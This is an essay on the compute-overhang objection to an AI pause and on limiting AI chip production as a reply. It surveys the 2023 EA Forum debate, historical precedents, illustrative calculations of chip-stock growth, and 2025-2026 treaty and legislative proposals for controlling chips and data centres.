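# Limiting chip production as an answer to the compute-overhang objection to an AI pause

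## The overhang objection to a pause, 2023 to 2024

An AI pause is a government-enforced halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Supporters hope it would give researchers time to learn how to control such systems and societies time to prepare for them. The compute-overhang objection is that a pause would make matters worse. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, developers would use them all as soon as it ended, and AI would then advance faster than people could cope with. One answer is to limit chip production as well as training.

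Compute is the computing power available to train or run AI. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. A training run is the one-off computation that produces an AI model, and inference is running the model after training. Most pause proposals would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute but allow smaller runs and inference. An overhang is how far developers could quickly scale up training if the law let them. It is convenient to measure in factors of ten. If developers could immediately do a run 100 times larger than the largest legal one, the overhang is two factors of ten.

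An overhang can grow because AI chips get better or because there are more of them. Price-performance, the computing power that a given sum of money buys, measures the improvement. The chip stock is all the AI chips in existence, whoever holds them. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same ability from less compute, increases what any stock of chips can do. A government could hold the hardware back by capping or banning the production of new AI chips in fabs, the factories that make them. This chip-production limit would restrict how many chips are added to the stock each year. A stockpiling limit, which restricts how many AI chips any one holder may gather, changes who has the chips but not how many there are.

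### The debate of September 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. No pause followed, but the letter drew attention to slowing AI down as a policy. That September, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an AI Pause Debate on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Those who agreed to take part included David Manheim, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, Quintin Pope of Oregon State University and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI.

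In his summary of the exchange on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. They also roughly agreed that a pause would require governments to ban models that took more training compute than, say, GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out. They disagreed about whether this could work and whether it would do any good. None of them would defend a simple six-month pause, though many had signed the letter.

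Compute overhang was one of Alexander's reasons for that. AI improves because people find better methods and because hardware gets faster and cheaper. Alexander wrote that a pause might slow progress on methods slightly but would not slow hardware at all, so companies would take six months of hardware progress in one jump when the pause ended. Gradual progress is safer, because people can find the faults in fairly simple systems before much stronger ones arrive. But six months of better chips would be a small jump. At the rate of improvement Belrose used in the debate, a given budget would buy about 15 percent more compute at the end of such a pause than at its start, so the objection matters only for a pause that lasts years.

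In the thread under the debate's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts warned that people used "overhang" in many ways and asked writers to specify which they meant. By then, it most often meant how far labs could quickly scale up the largest training run, especially after a ban on large runs ended. An older use concerns running AI rather than training it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes and rejects the argument that developers should push ahead while hardware is scarce, because if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's hardware just to run, no single breakthrough can suddenly set thousands of them going. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this argument as a reason for speed in 2023. Belrose pressed a different worry, about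 what would happen when a ban on training ended, which one can share while rejecting Altman's reasoning.

### Belrose's argument from better chips

Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so safety depends on observing how an AI behaves, working out a correction, and applying it before a much stronger system appears. A fast takeoff, in which AI ability rises too quickly for people to test and correct each new system, would ruin this feedback process. Belrose placed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended) in such scenarios. She also thought them unlikely by default, because each further gain in a model's ability requires disproportionately more training compute. She objected that a pause could cause a fast takeoff that would otherwise probably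 not happen.

A pause designed by its advocates might cover hardware research, but Belrose argued that one governments would actually enact would not. Neither the open letter nor the campaign group PauseAI had asked for a ban on hardware research. Such a ban would also be politically much harder to get than a ban on training, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI, are also used in consumer electronics and for many commercial and scientific purposes. Belrose also doubted that a worldwide pause was attainable, and feared that the powers needed to enforce one could lead to tyranny.

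If hardware research continues during a pause, the same money will buy more compute when the pause ends. GPU price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. These overhangs are about 1.2 and 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the pause were lifted all at once, developers could use all of the extra compute for training immediately.

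Lifting a pause gradually helps only in part, because chips keep improving while the restrictions are phased out. If a ten-year pause were followed by a five-year phase-out, developers would absorb the four doublings accumulated during the pause plus two new ones in those five years. That is one doubling every ten months, compared with one every two and a half years from chip improvements alone. Belrose also doubted that governments would manage an orderly schedule, because pressure to drop the restrictions quickly would grow as countries outside the pause caught up.

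Better chips would make existing models more capable even before a pause was lifted. A language model does better work when it can draft many ideas, compare them and check its own reasoning, all of which uses inference compute. Cheaper compute therefore strengthens existing models without a new training run. Later measurements suggest that Belrose was right to single this out. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster than its raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Yet the point is somewhat at odds with the rest of the essay, because abilities gained through inference during a pause arrive gradually, where researchers can study them, and the jump at the end then starts from a higher base.

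The 2.5-year figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing, and is an average over its dataset of 470 GPU models. Among the models that machine-learning researchers typically used, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, which would make the ten-year gain about 28-fold. Among the top GPUs at any given time, it doubled every 2.95 years, which would make the gain about 10-fold. The pace has since picked up. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI found that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the ten-year gain would be more than fiftyfold. But three years is a short period on which to base such a projection, and the gains were uneven, with hardly any until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling per year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales.

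All these figures measure chip performance per dollar, not the number of chips. A developer's compute is its budget multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, and Belrose held the budget constant, whereas real budgets have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, far faster than price-performance, and most of the difference comes from spending on more chips. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, at least until early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the sixteenfold increase amounts to about two years of growth. It would still be hard to absorb overnight, but most of the overhang from a long pause would come from ten more years of chip production, which Belrose's calculation leaves out.

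### Precedents in other technologies

The overhang objection assumes that progress quickly returns to its earlier trend once a restriction is lifted. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger checked whether this had happened elsewhere. He looked for a clear upward trend, followed by a flat stretch and then a rapid climb back to where the trend would have led. The flat stretch had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the climb had to come from an input that had improved in the meantime, as chips would during an AI pause. He reviewed 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress and the 135 entries in the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, several hundred graphs in all, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again. He found no examples of overhang.

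The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war, and the record did not advance significantly until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took it. Military demand had driven the development of jet engines in the meantime. The record then rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Optical cables show the expected pattern more clearly, but their pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cable needed three simultaneous changes to work. Progress in particle accelerators stopped and started for similar reasons. Heninger could find no usable series of production costs for American Prohibition (1920 to 1933). Alcohol consumption was lower after it than before, which hardly suggests that a stored-up improvement had made alcohol suddenly cheap.

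Readers suggested a better example of an overhang, the interwar US navy. The Washington Naval Conference had effectively ended the building of new battleship fleets, and the treaty lapsed in 1936. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime. When war came, American carrier strength rose more than eightfold by one reader's weighting, and the navy's total tonnage went from about 2 million in 1940 to over 11 million in 1945. Heninger found tonnage data that showed an overhang for the US navy, perhaps for the Italian one, and for no other great power. He stopped trusting the data after talking to a naval history blogger, because it mixed warships with auxiliaries and seemed in places to be off by a factor of ten. The war also weakens the example. The United States built carriers because it was at war with Japan, and it would have built many whether or not a treaty had held it back earlier.

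The search found one weak match and one doubtful one. How much that counts against an AI overhang depends on why matches are so rare. Heninger's explanation is that bans seldom end cleanly and that they scare off investors and students, not all of whom come back. When biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines. If complete reversals are this rare, the hundreds of graphs contain very few tests of what follows one, and the "No" is better evidence that governments rarely lift bans outright than that lifting one would be harmless. Heninger claimed only that overhang should not be the default expectation. He used nuclear power as a comparison. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that would come from extending the 1960s cost trend to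 the present.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog gave a reason why AI might break the pattern. In many technologies, the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, so nothing builds up. In AI, the commenter suggested, the bottleneck might be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. The growth of the largest training runs since then fits this explanation well. But the premise that compute would keep getting cheaper during a pause may not hold, because AI developers are among the biggest buyers of the chips. Jet engines could improve without racing cars because racing cars made up effectively none of the market for them.

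### Whether a pause would cut the demand for chips

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published later, makes the fullest case that hardware progress would not continue unchanged during a pause. It first compares AI capability rising by one point a year for ten years with capability held flat for nine years and then rising ten points in the tenth. Anyone who wants time to study strong models should prefer the steady rise. But this comparison assumes that capability would fully catch up after the pause, which the essay disputes. Progress depends on chips, algorithms, supporting tools and skilled teams. During a pause, all of these would attract less money, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missed work has to be done in sequence, so developers could not make it all up at once by spending more afterwards.

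The essay also argues that a pause might not reduce the time available for safety research. Those who fear an overhang mostly want a long period of work with nearly dangerous models, and many of them expect that period to last only a couple of years even without a pause. A pause would shorten that period much only if developers used up the overhang within months. If refitting data centres, rebuilding teams and carrying out the new training runs took two years, safety researchers would lose nothing. If superintelligent AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause would give them more time.

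The essay cited the chip shortage of 2023 as evidence, arguing that manufacturers that expanded so cautiously in a boom would surely be more cautious still if their largest customers stopped buying. Commenters replied that the shortage might equally have come from physical limits on how fast anyone can build, or from Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist gains by producing less. They also said that Nvidia had grown by selling chips for video games, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep rising with or without new ones. One commenter thought that halting only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place, because algorithm research and chip production would continue almost as before.

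Another commenter estimated that after a three-year pause a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute, better algorithms would contribute a further factor of 64, and larger budgets a factor of eight, for a combined increase of about 32,000-fold. The hardware estimate, which extrapolated from a fourfold gain between two generations of gaming card, now looks too high. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, close to three years, the AI chip performance that a dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI.

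Chip production then responded strongly to demand for AI. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in October 2026 that these additions had kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of some 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. Altman had cited scarce hardware as a reason to hurry, but he then set about building much more of it. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* takes this as a sign that the reason had been an excuse. Had governments stopped frontier training in 2022, much of this stock would probably not exist. The essay was right about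 that, and its critics were wrong to treat the supply of chips as a fixed background trend.

A pause that began in late 2026 would come in a different market. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply between them at the end of 2025, counting inference as well as research and training. The rest went to smaller developers, openly released models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, image and audio generation, and other uses, none of which depend on anyone's next frontier training run. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla (2026) found that demand for running models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them. The bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, rather than a lack of orders.

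When demand for chips exceeds what the industry can make, losing some buyers shortens the waiting list before it reduces production. A halt to the largest training runs would therefore have little effect on chip output in its first years. A long halt might have more, because spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, and investors who had given up on stronger models might not keep increasing it. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. The commenter's 90 percent is a guess, but for the kind of pause most advocates wanted in 2023, it seems more accurate than the essay's prediction that every input would dry up together.

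## The reply: limit the chips as well as the training

The reply to the overhang objection is that governments should also limit chip production during a pause, so that developers have fewer chips to use when it ends. Governments would have to order the cut, because losing some AI customers would hardly affect chipmakers in the first years of a pause.

Nobody in the 2023 debate made this argument in full. Zach Stein-Perlman came closest, in a blog post about when overhang matters, and commenters on Belrose's essay supplied parts of it.

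### When a pause leads to faster progress later

Before the debate, Stein-Perlman imagined a government cap on training compute in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. He concluded that the cap would cause rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and if they could then get most of the way back to where they would have been without it.

Stein-Perlman compared two simplified models of what follows a pause. In one, progress has an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the law allows. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind for good. Suppose the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year before a two-year pause. If developers could catch up fully, they would go straight to runs 16 times larger than the last legal one. If progress merely resumed, they would need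 two years to reach that size. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between but did not know where. A company considering pausing alone faces the same uncertainty, because it would keep its lead in the first case and lose two years of it in the second.

To choose between the models, he suggested asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of that size in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, progress depends mostly on compute, and developers with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, they would also need the know-how that accumulates between one generation of models and the next. He also asked whether a leading lab could already manage a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times GPT-4's, without wasting most of the compute. In a comment to Belrose, he pointed out that companies had only recently spent more than $10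 million on training a language model and wondered why nobody had spent a billion. He guessed that returns fell off sharply beyond a hundredfold increase, or that engineers could not get so many chips to work together. The largest runs kept growing fast after that, so neither obstacle stopped developers from scaling up step by step, but it is still unclear whether they could have skipped the steps.

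One reason to doubt that developers would fully catch up after a pause is that they would have missed practice. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. AI progress also leads to more progress, since better models speed up research, earn money for larger runs, and attract investors and staff. Frightening abilities might put people off, but Stein-Perlman expected the overall effect to be positive, so a pause would cost developers some of the growth they would need to return to the old curve. This argument is weaker for a pause that covers only large training runs, because existing models would still earn money and help researchers.

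Whether a cap ends suddenly depends mostly on politics. It could expire without renewal, a court could strike it down, or legislators could repeal it after a scare about a rival country. Stein-Perlman considered a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. He advised governments to decide from the start what would follow a cap, and he preferred safety audits of large runs, or a cap that rises gradually, to one that just ends. His example in the debate was a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP that doubles every year.

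A pause might be worthwhile even if a rapid catch-up follows. The main drawback of a rapid catch-up is that it shortens the period just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have strong models to study and governments have a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. But Stein-Perlman told Belrose that he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. He was more pessimistic than she was about making AI safe, and more hopeful that research on existing models would help. On that view, a pause can be worthwhile if the overhang stays small, and a chip limit is one way to keep it small.

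### Raising the cost of compute

Stein-Perlman ended his post by calling the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong". He wrote that overhang "clearly doesn't apply" to some ways of slowing AI, and gave "increasing the cost of compute" as one of two examples. A cap on training leaves chips that developers can use later. If compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it, so they have less to use when the restrictions end.

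Stein-Perlman did not propose a ban on chip production, or say how a government might make compute more expensive. A production limit would raise the price because the same buyers would compete for fewer chips. A tax on large training runs would also raise developers' costs, but fabs could keep selling chips to other customers, and those chips would still exist when the tax ended. The word "clearly" is therefore justified only for policies that make chips scarce. He also noted, but set aside, the possibility that a rapid fall in the cost of compute could let labs scale up quickly. Lifting a chip limit could cause such a fall, though only as fast as manufacturers could make new chips.

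In the thread under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, he argued separately that some pauses might last until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Suppose that AGI would otherwise appear in 2030 from a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, and that governments cap training runs at 10²⁸. Better algorithms and more inference compute would eventually make AGI possible under that cap. Developers would never scale up training all at once, so the overhang would not matter. He acknowledged that nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, and so nobody knows where to set the cap.

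This route avoids a sudden jump in training, but it doesn't limit the number of chips available to run the AGI. One reader of the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 10,000 GPUs to train and needed perhaps eight to run. On those figures, the training chips could run more than a thousand copies. If chips piled up for years under a training ceiling, far more would be available to run the first AGI than when the ceiling was imposed. A production limit would reduce that number. It would also slow the growth in inference compute on which Stein-Perlman's route partly depends, so AGI would take longer to arrive.

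### What the other debaters wanted

In a footnote, Belrose credited PauseAI with recognising that hardware restrictions might eventually be necessary, although its main proposal left them out. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who supported an indefinite global pause, also thought hardware restrictions could come later. He thought it would be enough for the first few years to require the few large chipmakers and data-centre vendors to build detection and remote shut-off into their products, while regulators lowered the training limit as algorithms improved. Restrictions on hardware development would follow once forbidden runs became too cheap to police. But a late limit cannot remove the chips that fabs made while governments waited. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, a three-year wait would leave the world with nearly 16 times as much compute as at the start. Another commenter, Max H, wanted to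 pause hardware progress as well as AI research from the beginning, but declined to say how realistic that was.

David Manheim challenged the assumption that a pause would end abruptly. His *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposed an open-ended international moratorium on dangerous models. Experts would relax the rules for one kind of system at a time, as they came to agree that it was safe. He did not discuss overhang there. His immediate steps were to monitor AI systems, enforce existing laws, and pass laws that, from 2025, would ban models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. In the comments, he supported monitoring devices on chips, restrictions on cloud computing, and export controls, mainly to keep countries such as Iran, Russia and North Korea from developing advanced AI. These measures affect who can use chips and for what, but none of them limits how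 many chips the world makes. In an exchange with Belrose about tyranny, he mentioned stopping GPU production as an extreme, in contrast to an ordinary treaty and inspections.

Manheim agreed with Belrose that a temporary stop followed by the removal of all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, but he objected that nobody was advocating one. That was a fair description of the people in the debate, but Belrose was predicting what governments would do, which might not be what any advocate wanted. Manheim soon wrote a follow-up, *How Could a Moratorium Fail?*, which Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. In it, Manheim said Matthew Barnett had convinced him that a naive pause for a fixed period was more plausible than he had thought, and he agreed with Barnett about how bad it might be.

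The best reason to include chips in a pause is that the ending might be badly managed. Plans to lift the restrictions gradually work only if successive governments keep to the schedule, and Belrose doubted that they would. A production limit depends less on their discipline, because even if a new government abolished every restriction overnight, developers could still use only the chips that existed.

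### Production, stockpiling and chip research

Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, argued for the strictest kind of production limit, a full halt to making and selling new AI chips for data centres. This would prevent any further build-up, but owners could keep using the chips they had, and better algorithms would let developers do more with them. To deal with improving algorithms, Knaan Harpaz suggested that governments lift the halt in steps.

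A stockpiling limit makes it harder for any one developer to gather enough chips for an enormous training run, and it discourages developers from hoarding chips in readiness for the end of a pause. Without a limit, a developer with a tenth of the world's chips could scale up tenfold by obtaining all the others, even if no new chips were made, though in practice most owners would have their own uses for them. But if the limit ended along with the pause, developers could buy or rent chips from everyone who had accumulated them in the meantime, and signing a rental contract is much faster than building a fab. The rule would also have to cover rented chips and joint training runs from the start, or several companies could each stay under the limit and pool their chips.

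A ban on chip research would address the overhang Belrose calculated, which came entirely from better chips. Stein-Perlman agreed with her that leaving hardware research out of a pause might create a training overhang. But a research ban would not stop fabs from making existing designs in ever larger numbers. Designs already finished would probably keep reaching the market for some time, so the ban would do more in a ten-year pause than in a two-year one.

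### An illustrative two-year pause

To compare these policies, we can assume that a two-year pause begins today, that no chips retire, and that both chip output and the chip stock grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate Juniewicz and You reported for new capacity. If today's stock, measured by total compute, is 1, then without a chip limit it reaches 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 by the end of the pause, a rise of 0.80 orders of magnitude.

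Now suppose governments freeze chip output at its rate on the first day. A stock that grows smoothly by 2.5-fold a year is, at any moment, adding chips at a yearly rate of ln 2.5, or about 0.92, times its current size. Two years at the first-day rate add 1.83 times the starting stock, so the stock reaches about 2.8 times its starting size, a rise of 0.45 factors of ten. If governments halt production altogether, the stock stays at its starting size.

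Estimating the effect of a research ban requires one more assumption, that part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from price-performance improving at Epoch AI's recent rate of 49 percent a year. Spending must then be growing about 1.7-fold a year to account for the rest. If a ban stopped chips improving from the first day but spending kept growing, the stock would reach 4.2. If governments instead froze spending on chips and let the chips improve, the stock would reach 3.8.

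| Policy during the two-year pause | Chip stock at the end (start = 1) | Rise in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No chip limit, or a stockpiling limit alone | 6.25 | 0.80 |
| Ban on chip research, with spending still growing | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Freeze on chip spending, with chips still improving | 3.8 | 0.58 |
| Freeze on output, measured in compute | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| Halt to production | 1 | 0 |

New chips would add these amounts to the overhang if a developer could use the same share of the world's stock, for the same length of time, at the end of the pause as at the beginning. A freeze on output removes a little over two-fifths of the increase, and only a halt removes all of it. The unit in which governments set the limit also matters, because a cap on the number of chips would let total compute keep rising as each chip got better, much as the freeze on spending does.

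The effect of a cap also depends on which production level it is based on. In this example, the stock grew from 0.4 to 1 in the year before the pause, so fabs added 0.6, about a third less than the annual rate they had reached by the end of that year. Capping annual production at the previous year's total would hold the stock to 2.2 after two years, compared with 2.8 under a cap at the year-end rate.

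A freeze becomes more effective the longer it lasts, because production under it adds the same amount of compute every year while unrestricted output keeps multiplying. After five years at these rates, the unrestricted stock would be almost 100 times its starting size, and the stock under a freeze about 5.6 times. The larger figure is not a forecast, because shortages of power, money or fab capacity would probably slow unrestricted production well before then. If they did, the freeze would make less difference.

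A freeze on chip output would also work well with Stein-Perlman's rising ceiling on training. If the ceiling doubled every year, it would rise fourfold in two years. An unrestricted chip stock would grow faster than that, widening the gap between what developers could train and what they were legally allowed to train by a factor of about 1.6. If output were frozen, the stock would grow more slowly than the ceiling, and the gap would shrink by about 30 percent even though chip production continued.

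## Proposals that would limit chips, and whether they could be enforced

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed a government "compute reserve". Putting AI chips into a reserve would slow their use, but fabs would still make them. The reserve would be a stockpile that a later government could release all at once.

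Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 went further. How well each one answers the overhang objection depends on whether it stops fabs from making chips, only tracks the chips, or only restricts how their owners use them. If inspections ever ended, a registered chip in a data centre would add as much to an overhang as a chip in a warehouse.

### A treaty that tracks chips and might cap them

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and it might last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs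 would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Member countries would have 120 days to gather their AI chips into declared data centres. The rule would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden training run would be impractical for anyone who stayed below the limit.

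Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared data centre, and production would have to stop only at plants where they could not do this. The treaty's Executive Council could also cap yearly output at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows "modest expansion" for approved uses. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed, so either could block a cap.

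The cap is meant to prevent breakout, in which a country leaves the treaty and builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual work) before anyone can stop it. The more chips a country has when it leaves, the faster it could do this. The overhang objection concerns the same chips, but in a case where the restrictions end for everyone. A cap would help in both cases, but existing chip factories could return to full output as soon as the cap ended. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for the machines that make chips. Even sales between members would need the council's approval, because a factory can keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip lasts.

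The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, which would reduce the overhang that Belrose calculated. These restrictions alone would still let the chip stock grow a good deal, as in the two-year example above. If the council also capped output near the replacement level, the stock would barely grow. Preventing a large overhang would therefore depend mostly on the council using its power to cap output, which it might never do.

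Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips. If countries dismantled the whole supply chain and the existing chips, a government that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild the hardware. They decided against a ban because they think inspectors can track chips well enough, and because chips have uses other than building superintelligence. They would consider a ban on production if tracking proved impossible.

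### Production caps and a full halt

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs above a set amount of compute. The system would build limits into chips, register chips and their buyers, and control exports and production. Governments would decide in advance how many chips companies could make or sell. Production caps are only one part of the system, which Al Ramiah and colleagues argue would fail if any of its technical, tracking or legal controls were missing.

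Joep Meindertsma, who co-wrote the paper, belongs to PauseAI, which Belrose cited in 2023 as evidence that a real pause would not cover hardware. His involvement makes it harder to cite the group that way. But Belrose was predicting what governments would enact, and no government has capped chip production for the sake of AI safety.

Knaan Harpaz's February 2026 proposal for a hardware moratorium is the only one of these plans that would certainly stop production of new AI chips for data centres. Governments would enforce it through export controls on chipmaking machines and agreements with the companies that run the fabs. Enforcement would depend mainly on the agreements at first, because the fabs already own enough machines to keep producing.

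### The American data-centre bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity bills and the environment. The Senate bill would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It would not limit training runs or chip production.

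New chips would therefore have to be installed elsewhere. Existing American data centres could not take many, because the ban includes upgrades. The bill would also ban exporting chips for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, since their laws would have to deal with job losses and the distribution of AI wealth as well as safety. But TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and the export ban might not cover chips shipped directly from there to a data centre in the Gulf. That would depend on how American export law treats foreign goods that rely on American designs or tools.

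Companies could also store chips until the moratorium ended, which would create the backlog that critics of a pause fear. But storage would be expensive. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, a stored chip loses about a third of its value in a year. Most companies would probably order fewer chips instead, so the bill might reduce production indirectly, unless foreign buyers took the rest. Nobody could use the stored chips in large numbers without new buildings, either, and the moratorium would have stopped construction.

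The bill has not passed, but its prospects have improved. In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave it little chance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The week before, Republican senator Josh Hawley had asked for his own data-centre moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce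 it.

Much of the public anger behind the bill is about electricity prices and pollution, so a moratorium might end for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Hawley has also cosponsored a bill that would make data centres supply their own power. If such a law satisfied voters, Congress might let construction resume while researchers were no closer to making AI safe.

| Proposal | Production of new AI chips | Tracking and use |
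|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Continues, with an optional cap | Inspectors track chips and enforce training limits |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button | Caps or quotas | Registers of chips and buyers, with limits built into hardware |
| Knaan Harpaz's moratorium | Stops for data-centre chips | Owners keep using existing chips |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | No limit | No new or upgraded AI data centres, and an export ban |

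### Why fabs are easier to watch than software

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants use the generation of manufacturing technology behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that these chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that fabs use to print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could cover most of the world's production by watching a few sites.

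Software has no choke point, because a better training method can be sent by email, and a government that finds one copy learns little about how many others exist. Data centres are easier to find than software but harder to find than fabs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about a site with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty with fewer than 100. A leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build, which is why Knaan Harpaz would rather control fabs than police how people use compute.

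It is harder to tell what a fab is making. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh trucks as they left a factory and sometimes x-ray them, but they were looking for something the size of a missile. Inspectors can learn far less from the outside of a chip. They can recognise today's AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, but designs change, and a company trying to evade a limit would have reason to change them.

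A complete halt is the easiest rule to check, because any new AI chip breaks it. A cap requires inspectors to count chips, and a tracking system requires them to follow chips for years. But a halt makes cheating more valuable. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives a country a bigger advantage if nobody else can buy new ones than if everyone else's stock is growing.

### Civilian uses, cost and countries that stay out

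A chip limit need not affect most consumer products that contain GPUs, though Belrose had raised the effect on these products as a political obstacle. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips and that hardly any individuals own the equivalent of 16 H100s. The difficult cases are data-centre chips used for weather forecasting, medical image processing and scientific simulations. Knaan Harpaz accepts that a halt would disrupt this work but replies that existing chips would keep running. That would help for a few years, but chips wear out, so a long halt would eventually leave these users with less compute than they have now. Allowing enough production to replace the compute lost as chips wear out would avoid this problem.

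Knaan Harpaz puts the industry's losses from a chip limit in the trillions of dollars and expects a recession, but argues that stopping later will cost even more as the economy comes to depend on AI spending. This is a reason to act early only for those who already think a halt is necessary. A strict training pause would itself destroy much of the value of the AI developers. The additional loss from a production limit would fall mainly on Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, who could otherwise keep selling chips for inference. Some of the world's richest companies would therefore have a strong reason to oppose a chip limit even if they could accept a training pause.

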